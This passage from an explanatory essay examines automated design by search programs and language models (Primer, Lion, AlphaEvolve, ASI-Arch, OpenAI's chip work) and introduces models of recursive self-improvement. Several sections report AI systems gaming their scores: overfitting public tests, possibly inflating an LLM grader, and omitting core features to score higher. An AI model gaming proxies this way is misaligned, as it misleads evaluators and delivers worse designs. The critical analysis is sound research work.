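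Their results make it possible to separate the effect of Swish from that of the gate around it. The loss below is the logarithm of perplexity on unseen text, so lower is better.

| Activation function | Loss without a gate | Loss with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.838 | 1.803 |
| GELU (a hand-designed function shaped like Swish) | 1.838 | 1.792 |
| Swish | 1.847 | 1.789 |
| None | – | 1.798 |

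On its own, Swish did slightly worse than ReLU. SwiGLU improved on the ReLU baseline by 0.049, but a gate with no activation function gave 0.040 of that, so most of the benefit comes from the gate, which people designed. Inside the gate, Swish beat GELU by 0.003, which is no larger than the standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.006 across repeated runs of these networks stopped an eighth of the way through training. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference between the two at 1.2 billion weights, where gated GELU and SwiGLU both averaged 48.3% on twelve language tests and differed by far less than the noise.

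The Evolved Transformer ended with a loss of 1.863, worse than the baseline. On English-to-German translation, the task it had evolved for, it scored 26.58 BLEU against the baseline's 26.62. It needed 11% fewer operations but completed 12% fewer training steps per second, so the operation count was again a poor guide to speed. Its summaries of news articles scored 10.8, against 17.8 for the baseline.

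Most hand-designed changes failed too. Narang and colleagues sort the successful ones into three groups. Some were small, such as the gates and RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling the numbers that pass between layers. Others added weights or took longer to run. The rest were first developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for their tests, which suggests that an improvement often depends on details of the software and settings its inventors used.

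They considered whether programming errors or poor tuning could explain the result. They contacted the inventors of twelve techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new version was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one failed design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss early in training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the baseline's 2.182. However, one design is a small sample, and settings that people had chosen for the ordinary Transformer naturally favour it. Shazeer, who invented the gated variants, also co-wrote the study. Only two of the more than forty designs came from search, so the study can't show whether search produces lasting improvements less often than people do.

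### Primer and squared ReLU

Google's next search, *Primer* (So et al., 2021), had much more freedom. It used evolution to rewrite the Transformer block as a program made of elementary operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. Nearly every design in such a space is bad. Among random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Small trials that began with random programs got nowhere, so the search had to start from copies of the Transformer.

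The search evaluated about 25,000 candidate programs by their perplexity after a fixed amount of training. Early stopping reduced the average compute per candidate to 1.1 TPU-hours, or about 27,500 TPU-hours for the whole search. The winning program contained both useful and useless changes. One multiplied some values by −1.12, which had no effect. Another shared weights between two parts of the attention layer, which generally made results worse. Researchers then tested the changes separately and recommended two. The first squares the output of ReLU, so an input of 3 becomes 9 and an input of −3 becomes 0. The second adds a small convolution to the three sets of numbers that the attention layer uses.

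So and colleagues claim that Primer, at 500 million weights, reached the quality of the original T5 architecture with 4.2 times less computation. They also report that at 1.9 billion weights it needed a third of the Transformer's training computation, and that the savings grew with scale. The factor of 4.2 comes from a comparison with the original T5 design, which lacked the gated feed-forward layers that other developers were already adopting. If these figures held generally, Primer would be one of the most important improvements of the period.

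Squared ReLU has since done fairly well against a stronger baseline. Zhao and colleagues tested it among recent changes to a Llama-style model with SwiGLU, and at 1.2 billion weights it raised the average score from 48.3% to 48.8%. That is 2.4 times the standard deviation between baseline runs. Taken alone it would count as significant, but the study made 19 such comparisons. With a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false success is

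1 − 0.95^19 = 62%.

After correcting for this, the result for squared ReLU is no longer significant. Only two of the changes remain significant at 1.2 billion weights, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion. Squared ReLU gained 0.9 points at 3 billion weights, in a single run. It probably gives a small improvement, and at least it matches SwiGLU with a simpler layer. NVIDIA uses it in its Nemotron-4 models. The convolution's influence is less certain. Some later models that replace full attention with mechanisms that need less computation, such as Kimi Linear, apply a similar convolution in the same place, but hand-designed models had combined convolution with attention before Primer.

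### Searching for the training method

In 2020 Esteban Real, who had led the AmoebaNet work, and colleagues tried to evolve a whole learning algorithm. In AutoML-Zero, each candidate consists of three short programs: one sets up the memory, one makes a prediction, and one updates the memory using the right answer. All three start empty, and mutations add, remove or change single mathematical operations. The score is accuracy on simple tasks, such as telling two CIFAR-10 classes apart in shrunken images.

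Evolution first found linear models, then a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. Later it added noise to the inputs, rescaled the gradients and averaged the weights over the course of training. When training data were scarce, it found a technique similar to dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to prevent overfitting. The best algorithm reached about 84% on the two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, against 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network. Real and colleagues estimated that acceptable algorithms could be as rare as one in 10^12, so random search would have been very unlikely to find one. Evolution could clearly do more than choose from a large set of ready-made components. But it mostly found techniques that researchers already knew, and developers of large models did not adopt its algorithms.

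A later Google search started from the state of the art. Xiangning Chen and colleagues (2023) evolved optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights, beginning with the standard AdamW. People simplified the winning program by hand and called it Lion. For each weight w with gradient g, Lion keeps a running average m and does the following:

1. Compute c = 0.9m + 0.1g.
2. Move w by a fixed step in the direction opposite to the sign of c, and shrink w slightly.
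3. Replace m with 0.99m + 0.01g.

Lion uses only the sign of c, so a weight with c = 5 moves as far as one with c = 0.001, apart from the shrinkage. AdamW keeps two running averages per weight and Lion keeps one, which saves 40 gigabytes of memory in a model with 10 billion weights if each number takes four bytes. Hand-designed optimizers based on signs already existed. Chen and colleagues reported that Lion trained some image models with as little as a fifth of the computation, but that its results on language were similar to or better than Adam's. They also said that Google used Lion for a model in its search advertising.

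Independent tests on language models found that Lion had no clear speed advantage. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared five optimizers and found that all except plain gradient descent performed about equally well once tuned. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues (2025) tuned ten optimizers separately for models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, and Lion stayed close to AdamW. The fastest methods, including the hand-designed Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Wen and colleagues also showed why earlier papers had claimed larger speedups. In a widely copied recipe for a small model, changing AdamW's learning rate alone doubled its speed, so a carefully tuned new optimizer could appear twice as fast as AdamW when the only difference was the tuning.

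VeLO, from Luke Metz and colleagues at Google (2022), aimed to eliminate tuning by replacing the written update rule with a small neural network that reads the gradients and outputs the updates. Training this network on a large variety of tasks took about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly a hundred times the TPU time of Primer's search. An independent evaluation by Rezk and colleagues in 2023 found that VeLO had a critical setting that needed tuning for each problem, and that it was no faster than its competitors at reducing the training loss. Metz and colleagues had also reported that it worked less well on models much larger than those it had trained on, and large language models are larger still.

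### Dividing up the progress

Comparing these contributions with other advances requires a common unit, and Gundlach and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with a tenth of the computation, its gain is 10. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a total gain of about 22,000 for language models between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this total by removing individual inventions from small models, one at a time, and measuring how much worse the models trained.

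Most inventions turned out to be worth less than a factor of two. The large gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, and it grew with the amount of computation. For each design they fitted

loss − 1.9 = A × C^−α,

where C is the computation, 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and A and α are constants. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. To halve the avoidable part of the loss, an LSTM therefore needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000 times as much computation, and a Transformer about 1,700 times. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. By extrapolation it was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017.

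Extrapolating to 2023 gives a total of about 3,360. Since gains multiply, the table divides up the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% | Vaswani and colleagues, by hand |
| Compute-optimal scaling | 3.7 | 16% | Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, from curves fitted to over 400 training runs |
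| All other measured changes | 2.6 | 12% | Many groups, nearly all by hand |

Compute-optimal scaling corrected an earlier human mistake about how to balance model size against training text. Under the previous rule, ten times the computation meant a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. This required training a great many models, but people posed the question and drew the conclusion.

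Swish belongs to the last row. Mixture-of-experts models account for about a factor of two in that row, leaving roughly 1.3 for newer activation functions, normalization, position encodings and learning-rate schedules combined. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.17 for SwiGLU over GELU. At face value, that is 2% of the logarithm of the total. It falls to about half a percent if SwiGLU is credited with only its proportional share of the combined 1.3, and most of that comes from the gate rather than from Swish. The accounting does not include the other searched designs.

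The exact figures are uncertain because the test models had at most 29 million weights and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. If the fitted curves stay fixed at the small scale where the researchers measured them, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the scaling rule account for most of the gain throughout that range. The reconstruction is also lower than the estimate by Ho and colleagues by a factor of 6.5. The difference might come from better data or from many small inventions that nobody measured, some of which might be products of search.

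The Transformer combines older ideas that also came from human designers. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. These residual connections made very deep networks trainable, and every Transformer block uses them. Architecture searches later included the same kind of connection among their options.

Search has a better record in image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, fell 44-fold in seven years. EfficientNet-B0, which was designed by search, achieved that 44-fold reduction. The hand-designed ShuffleNet v2 had already achieved a reduction of about 25-fold, so EfficientNet-B0 improved on it by less than a factor of two. Some of that gain may have come from EfficientNet's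 training recipe and the hand-designed layers in its search space.

### Why the large items came from people

The search spaces are part of the explanation. In 2016, Zoph and Le's program searched for a better recurrent cell, but a year later the Transformer dropped recurrence altogether. No cell in the program's search space could have become a Transformer, however long the program ran. The later Primer search used a space wide enough to include radical alternatives, but these were so rare that the search had to start from the Transformer and stay near it.

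Another obstacle is that searches usually test candidates on small models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose benefit grows with computation may look modest or even harmful in small experiments. A search that scores thousands of small models would tend to discard it. Small experiments can also exaggerate a benefit. Primer's search selected an unusually wide feed-forward layer, which helped dramatically at 35 million weights but much less in larger models, so the researchers left it out of their final design. People also work mainly from small experiments, but they can have theoretical reasons for trying a disappointing idea at a larger scale.

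Search may be a better method than its small share of the credit suggests, because it also received few of the resources. A handful of teams ran the searches described here, and Quoc Le took part in most of the Google ones. Meanwhile, thousands of researchers were changing networks by hand, mostly without lasting effect, as the forty re-tested changes suggest. Of these manual changes, the accounting includes only the few that succeeded. A fair comparison would divide each approach's gains by the effort spent on it, but nobody has recorded the human effort.

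Established designs also benefit from years of tuning, and a newly searched design has to compete without it. Uneven tuning can distort comparisons between human designs too. Gundlach and colleagues concede that LSTMs might scale better if they received as much attention as Transformers have. They also found that gains overlap. Measured separately, the gains from each step between their LSTM and a modern Transformer multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the steps together give only 7.9. The credit a component deserves therefore depends on which others are already in place.

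*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large-scale training, but suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to it because they expected more computing power. If computing power had been fixed, they might have pursued other improvements, including the small refinements that search is good at finding.

Compute-equivalent gains measure reductions in the compute needed to train a model to a given loss. They exclude better chip layouts and changes that make a finished model more efficient to run, which was the main purpose of MnasNet and Puzzle. They also leave out companies' routine use of programs to tune learning rates and other settings, because developers seldom publish how much this saved. The accounting stops in 2023, before systems such as ASI-Arch, in which language models propose the architectures.

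## Language models as designers: which earlier limits still hold

Earlier search programs picked from options that people had listed. A language model can write the design itself, because a network's architecture can be written as Python code and a circuit as RTL, and the model's training text includes much of what people have published about both. If the older programs achieved little because they were narrow, their record is a poor guide to how language models will do, but it should still apply if the reason was that designs are hard to evaluate and check.

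### The search space

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system takes some earlier versions from its database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model (Gemini 2.0 at the time) writes a change to the code.
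4. The system runs the changed program, scores it and adds it to the database.

AlphaEvolve is still evolutionary search, with a language model making the mutations. The AmoebaNet search could only move a connection or swap one listed operation for another, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language, including Verilog, which engineers use to write RTL. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication that engineers had already optimised heavily, and that Google put the change into an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a regular tool for TPU design and quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who described the circuit as "counterintuitive yet efficient". Neither page gives the area or power saved, and both come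 from Google, which now offers AlphaEvolve to business customers.

ASI-Arch is a more ambitious attempt, aimed at whole network designs. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models try to improve DeltaNet, a hand-designed network that uses linear attention. The computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. One model receives notes on earlier experiments and writes a new design, another trains it and fixes errors in the code, and a third analyses the result for the next round. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. The researchers retested about 150 of these at 340 million weights, counted 105 as state of the art, and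 trained five at 1.3 billion.

ASI-Arch did not have to choose from a fixed list, but its designs stayed close to the literature. Xu and colleagues had given it about 150 summaries of ideas from roughly 100 papers. They then asked a language model to classify where each component of its designs came from. Among the 105 successful designs, 48.6% of the ideas came from the papers, 44.8% from the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% from neither, compared with 10.4% from neither among the other designs. The successful designs mostly combined gates and convolutions, which people had used for years. Xu and colleagues think a system should behave this way in such a specialised field. They may be right, but staying close to known ideas makes a break as large as the one from recurrent networks to the Transformer less likely.

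People also still decide how to state the problem. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, give an example from mathematics in which AlphaEvolve had to lower the known bound in an uncertainty inequality. AlphaEvolve lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and so did every other method they tried. They then rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. Every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, matched its published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt.

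Language models have thus removed the formal limit on the search space. A language model whose training data never mentioned Transformers could in principle write one, which Zoph and Le's controller could not have done. But language models still tend to stay close to published ideas and to the problem as people have framed it.

### The proxy and the goal

ASI-Arch's evaluator shares a weakness with those of the older searches. It screens candidates at 20 million weights, so it would probably discard an idea that helps only in large models. It also has a new weakness, because a third of each score is a grade from a language model that judges qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a persuasive explanation could raise this grade without any improvement in the design, and that the developers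 did not show the grades to be consistent. The grade's influence also grows during the search, because the scoring formula compresses large improvements in the other two measures, training loss and benchmark accuracy.

With 1.3 billion weights, the best of the five designs scored an average of 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet on 14 tests, while Mamba2, a strong hand-designed alternative, scored 0.34 points higher. But the best design's lead over DeltaNet was 1.52 points on the eight tests used in the search and 0.25 points on the six new ones. Xu and colleagues cite the gains on the new tests as evidence against overfitting. The much smaller lead on those tests suggests that much of the overall gain came from selecting designs by their scores on the first eight, although some of the new tests may just be hard to improve on.

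The rest may be partly noise. Gated DeltaNet, a later hand-made version of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower on average than the original in the same comparison, and 0.47 of that difference came from a single test, BoolQ. The ASI-Arch finalists trained on 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons of architectures at 1.3 billion weights even when each model trains on 100 billion.

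Every network in the comparison also trained on the same amount of text, although the five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. With equal computing time, DeltaNet would have trained on more text than the finalists. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a similar project with a team of GPT-6 Astra agents, deals with this by giving fewer training tokens to designs that need more compute.

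Better models do not solve this problem, and may exploit a flawed score more efficiently. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-style systems. Ten of the tasks were programming-contest problems, with public tests that the systems could use and private tests that they could not. Two of the four systems overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of these problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system gained 1,606.

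A test by OpenAI shows how the same thing can happen in chip design. OpenAI gave its models two small open-source processor cores and asked for more instructions per second. In one version, the models rewrote the existing core, and in the other they designed one from written requirements. All five models scored higher when they worked from requirements. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because the models could leave out features of the original cores, such as performance counters and extra instructions, which did little for speed on the test programs. The faster core would not be an improvement for a customer who needed those instructions. The scoring rules also allowed a core to take up to 16 times the original's area and used a clock speed estimated before layout. OpenAI recommends stricter limits on omitted features, area and clock speed estimates.

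For some tasks, though, the score measures almost exactly what the designer wants. A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a processor, and anyone can measure how long it takes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training, which Google DeepMind says sped up that kernel by 23% and cut total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for about 5% of training. Even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only that 5%. If Google's measurements are correct, AlphaEvolve slightly sped up the training of the models that it uses itself.

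### The cost of each evaluation

Language models reduce the number of candidates a search needs because their changes to a program often make sense, whereas random changes usually break it. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from small language models, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Novikov and colleagues say that thousands of samples are enough for AlphaEvolve, so it can use around 100 computing hours to evaluate each one. The GPT-6 Astra project is limited to 80 research iterations, compared with 1,773 experiments in ASI-Arch and 12,800 networks in Zoph and Le's first search.

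These systems still waste much of their effort. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines of code added during a search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Each run had 100 iterations, but the chain of changes from the starting program to the best one was typically only four to six steps long. Tuning numerical settings was the most common change, but changes to the program's structure were more likely to raise the score.

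Evaluating designs does not take much less computing time than before. ASI-Arch used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 830 GPU-days, and spent about half of that time on tiny models. Its total was roughly half of what the NASNet search took on older processors. A language model can propose a new layout for a large chip block in minutes, but the design tools may still take 72 hours to evaluate it. Synthesising a single multiplier is much quicker, which may be one reason the best-documented gains in chip design are in small arithmetic circuits.

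Agents can also write evaluators. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) claims that they can build performance models of proposed processors, extend simulators and explore the options in minutes rather than months. This saves a lot of programming, but an engineer must still check whether the new simulator is accurate, ultimately by comparing it with a manufactured chip.

Better RTL does not shorten manufacturing, which took six months for OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño. OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom to run trained models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), work on the RTL began in February 2025, tape-out followed in November, and the first chips arrived in May 2026. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, estimates that a typical project takes 18 to 24 months to reach tape-out, compared with nine for Jalapeño.

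It is unclear how much of the saving in design time came from AI. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Ho credits a very talented team working with AI, and says the team avoided difficult features such as stacking chips. Engineers also wrote more than half of the core in XLS, a hardware language with its own compiler, and reused some existing interface designs. Nobody has had the same team design a comparable chip without the models. A revised version of Jalapeño reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first, so the chip produced in nine months was not fully optimised.

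### Checking the results

Some older programs could not produce an incorrect design. PrefixRL, for example, searched only among circuits that add correctly. A language model has a wider search space and can write RTL that looks plausible but computes the wrong answer, so checking is more important.

When a language model rewrites an existing block, software can prove that the new version computes the same function as the original, as IBM's software did in the 1980s. Most of the convincing chip results are rewrites of this kind. Google's circuit edit had to pass such verification, and OpenAI used Synopsys tools to confirm that each rewrite preserved a block's behaviour.

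OpenAI began using a small model, o3-mini, on Jalapeño in early 2025. It now estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit, which runs parallel calculations, and by about 10% in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI says these changes work in the manufactured chips. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, it had reported area reductions of 10% for the matrix unit and 8% for the SIMD unit, which appears to be another name for the vector unit.

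The figures for the matrix unit agree, but those for the vector unit do not, and OpenAI has not said why. The 13% refers to standard cells. If the 8% referred to the whole unit, including its memories, and standard cells filled about 60% of it, both figures could be right. OpenAI may also have included more changes in the later estimate. Until it explains the difference, 8% to 13% is the safest reading.

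The gains are larger for smaller pieces. OpenAI reported improvements over human baselines of 56% for one type of multiplier and 21% for a block that computes dot products. For a whole unit, the saving is about a tenth of the area. If the two units together made up half the chip, the whole chip would be about 5% smaller. OpenAI does not say what share of the chip they occupy or how much effort engineers had put into the baselines. That effort matters because a first draft is much easier to beat than a circuit refined over several generations.

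The results with AMD address that last doubt, because AMD's designs have been through many generations. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area over heavily optimised baselines in AMD's main GPU design, but doesn't say which of the three measures the 14% applies to. It calls this about a year of normal progress in under five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing, and has verified gains below 10% in key blocks of its next processor. AMD is a better judge of the results than OpenAI, because it has its own experts and its own money at stake. But the account comes from OpenAI, which wants chip companies to use its models and is training one for them with Synopsys.

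A block designed from scratch has no original to compare it with, so engineers must check it against the specification, usually with tests and proofs. Language models now write these too. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that their agent took a simple processor from concept to a layout ready for tape-out in 12 hours without help. But if the same system writes both the design and its tests, it may misread the specification the same way in both, and the faulty design will pass its tests.

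Formal proof offers a partial solution. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends and developed a system from application software down to a small taped-out chip in five weeks, with a stated level of verification for each layer. Earlier systems of this kind took expert teams years. A small, trusted program checks the proofs, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote them. Someone still has to make sure the theorem describes what the chip is supposed to do, and a proof about logic does not establish that the layout will meet its timing targets.

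For those questions, Jalapeño's engineers relied on the standard tools. Ho says there is "no real alternative today" to conventional software for the final checks before tape-out. Language models have made verification work faster, perhaps much faster, but engineers still use conventional tools to decide whether to accept a design.

### Who sets the goal and the architecture

Novikov and colleagues write that in AlphaEvolve a human defines "what" and the system works out "how". Defining the goal can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had forgotten to specify only when they saw its output, much as Thompson had when his evolving circuits exploited the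 scoring formula.

The division of work was similar for Jalapeño. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI has not claimed that AI invented the chip's architecture, and attributes it to the company's engineers. In OpenAI's tests on small processors, the models made some architectural decisions, such as how to divide the work into stages, but people had already fixed the instruction set, the connections to the rest of the system and the measure of success.

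Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, says it has given AI a much larger share of a design than a rewritten multiplier. In *Redwood* (2026), the company reports that two human architects wrote a high-level specification for a chip that runs AI models, and that its AI system then generated the RTL, tests, proofs and software in under two weeks. Architect Labs has not taped out Redwood. The design runs on an FPGA at 250 MHz, which is good evidence that the logic works but weak evidence about how fast a finished chip would be or how much power it would use.

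Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that the company compared projected results for its chip, Redwood, with measured results for the Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer. The company projects that Redwood, made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process, would run models 1.75 times as fast as the Jetson on 47% less power. That is 3.3 times the performance per watt (1.75 ÷ 0.53), close to the 3.4 that the company advertises. The analyst Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Architect Labs also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it plans to sell AI-designed custom chips. Reuters reported in June that it had raised $24 million to build that business (*Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell custom chip*, 2026).

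Ricursive Intelligence, founded by Goldie and Mirhoseini of AlphaChip, has the most ambitious goal and the fewest results so far. The company's *World-Renowned AI Chip Design Pioneers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini Secure $35M* (2025) announces a plan to "close the recursive self-improvement loop between AI and the chips that fuel it", in which AI would design chips that are then used to train better AI. Investors have since put in another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion.

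In October 2026, Infobae reported the founders' claim that their system optimises a whole chip at once instead of block by block. Their example of a surprising design that worked, a ring-shaped arrangement of components, came from Google's AlphaChip. The company announced no production dates or new contracts with manufacturers. It has also presented no measurements of its own chips, so for now the company is evidence of what investors expect. Even in Goldie's description, engineers would contribute the ideas and AI would carry them out.

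### Baselines and replications

Random search was a strong competitor to neural architecture search, and Gideoni and colleagues ran the corresponding test for language models. Their simplest baseline asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. A second baseline also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. On nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, the first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact counts are unreliable, but ShinkaEvolve's elaborate procedure for choosing which earlier programs to build on had no clear advantage.

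AlphaEvolve's published results were better on some of the problems. In the kissing problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central one, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. The baselines found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of its search strategy.

"Random" also means something different here than it did in 2019. The quality of a random network from the DARTS space came from the people who had designed the space, whereas the quality of a random program from Gemini also comes from the model's training. The result therefore weakens the case for evolutionary search around a language model, but not for the model itself. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improves as the underlying model does, which fits this explanation.

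*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. That makes some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical claims more credible, but outsiders cannot test its claims about the TPU circuit or Gemini's training time. Xu and colleagues ran their own comparison of ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced valid results in 37.4% of attempts, against 8.3% for OpenEvolve. Its best design improved on DeltaNet's training loss by 6.4%, against 0.9% for OpenEvolve's. The comparison shows that a procedure built for the task beat a general one, but not whether learning from earlier experiments helps, because Xu and colleagues did not run ASI-Arch without its memory.

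Another of their results leaves that question open. The number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, and the paper's first version presented this as a scaling law for discovery. Independent attempts with a fixed chance of success would also produce a straight line. The designs improved over time, but the best result from random draws also improves as the number of draws grows.

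| Case | Comparison with an equal budget | Check by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | None for the TPU circuit or Gemini; a similar system did no better than simple sampling on mathematics | Partial for mathematics, none for Google's internal results |
| ASI-Arch | Against OpenEvolve, run by the developers | None found; the code and designs are public |
| Jalapeño | None | None for the area savings, though the chip works |
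| AMD's designs | None | AMD verified the gains in its next processor, according to OpenAI |
| Redwood | None | None |
| Ricursive | No results to compare | No results to check |

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs as ASI-Arch, so it is not a replication. Xu and colleagues repeated a shortened search twice with a newer model and got similar progress, which shows that the procedure is fairly stable. Another laboratory would still have to test whether the winning designs are really better than DeltaNet.

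### Do the precedents apply?

The optimistic view is that the earlier limits were specific to narrow programs and are now easing. Earlier search programs needed a new set of options for every task, while one language model can edit a circuit, speed up a kernel and write a proof. Unlike AlphaChip, it can also benefit from general progress in language models. Ho says that the models improved enormously during the Jalapeño project, and in OpenAI's processor tests the newest model had the highest average score on both cores. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* makes the strongest claim, that the field already has its equivalent of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing itself.

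The comparison with AlphaZero is a weak point in that argument. AlphaZero could play millions of games, and the rules determined the result of each with certainty and almost no computation. However capable the designer is, a simulator can only estimate how well a proposed processor will work. Finding out for certain requires manufacturing it, which takes months and is very expensive.

A sceptic can fairly describe the published results as local improvements within architectures that people chose. They include savings of 1% of training time and around a tenth of a unit's area, and accuracy gains of a fraction of a point. They look much like the results of PrefixRL or MnasNet, and they come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in them. The sceptical view is weaker as a forecast, because AlphaEvolve's 2025 results came from Gemini 2.0 and ASI-Arch's main search used o3 and GPT-4.1,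 and newer models are far more capable. Small gains can also be valuable when they apply to the most heavily used circuits in the world, and the AMD results, if they hold up, improved on designs that experts had already spent years refining.

The older record therefore seems a poor guide to what a program can propose and to how much engineering labour a company can save. It still seems useful for judging how far to trust a developer's score, because proxies, noise and missing baselines distort the new results in the same ways as the old ones. It also gives some reason to expect that architectural decisions will be automated last, because they are the hardest to score, though Redwood suggests that all the design work below that level could be automated soon.

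OpenAI's processor tests would be a good source of better evidence because the two cores and the synthesis tool are open-source and each trial is small. An outside group could fix the missing features and the area limit, measure the results after layout, and give simple sampling and simulated annealing the same budget as the most elaborate agent.

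## Models of a feedback loop between designer and design

According to Google, AlphaEvolve cut the training time of the models it runs on by about 1%. OpenAI's models improved circuits in a chip built to run their successors. In both cases the design benefits the designer, as it did earlier when IBM used its existing mainframes to design the next ones. The effect of such a loop depends on how much each improvement helps with the next round of design, and researchers have built several models to estimate this.

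### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good put forward the basic argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) and gave it its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
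3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

The third step is plausible if anyone can build such a machine. People designed the first one, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. But the conclusion also depends on the premise that each better designer produces a proportionately better successor. The record of automated design bears mainly on this premise.

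Even if every machine designs a better one, the result may not be an explosion. Suppose the first round of redesign makes a machine 10% better, and each later round gains half as much as the one before. The total gain levels off at 20%, or about 21% if the gains compound. If every round gained 10% instead, the machine would be twice as good after eight rounds and would keep improving without limit, which would be an explosion.

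In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", the growth a mind gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

### Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules

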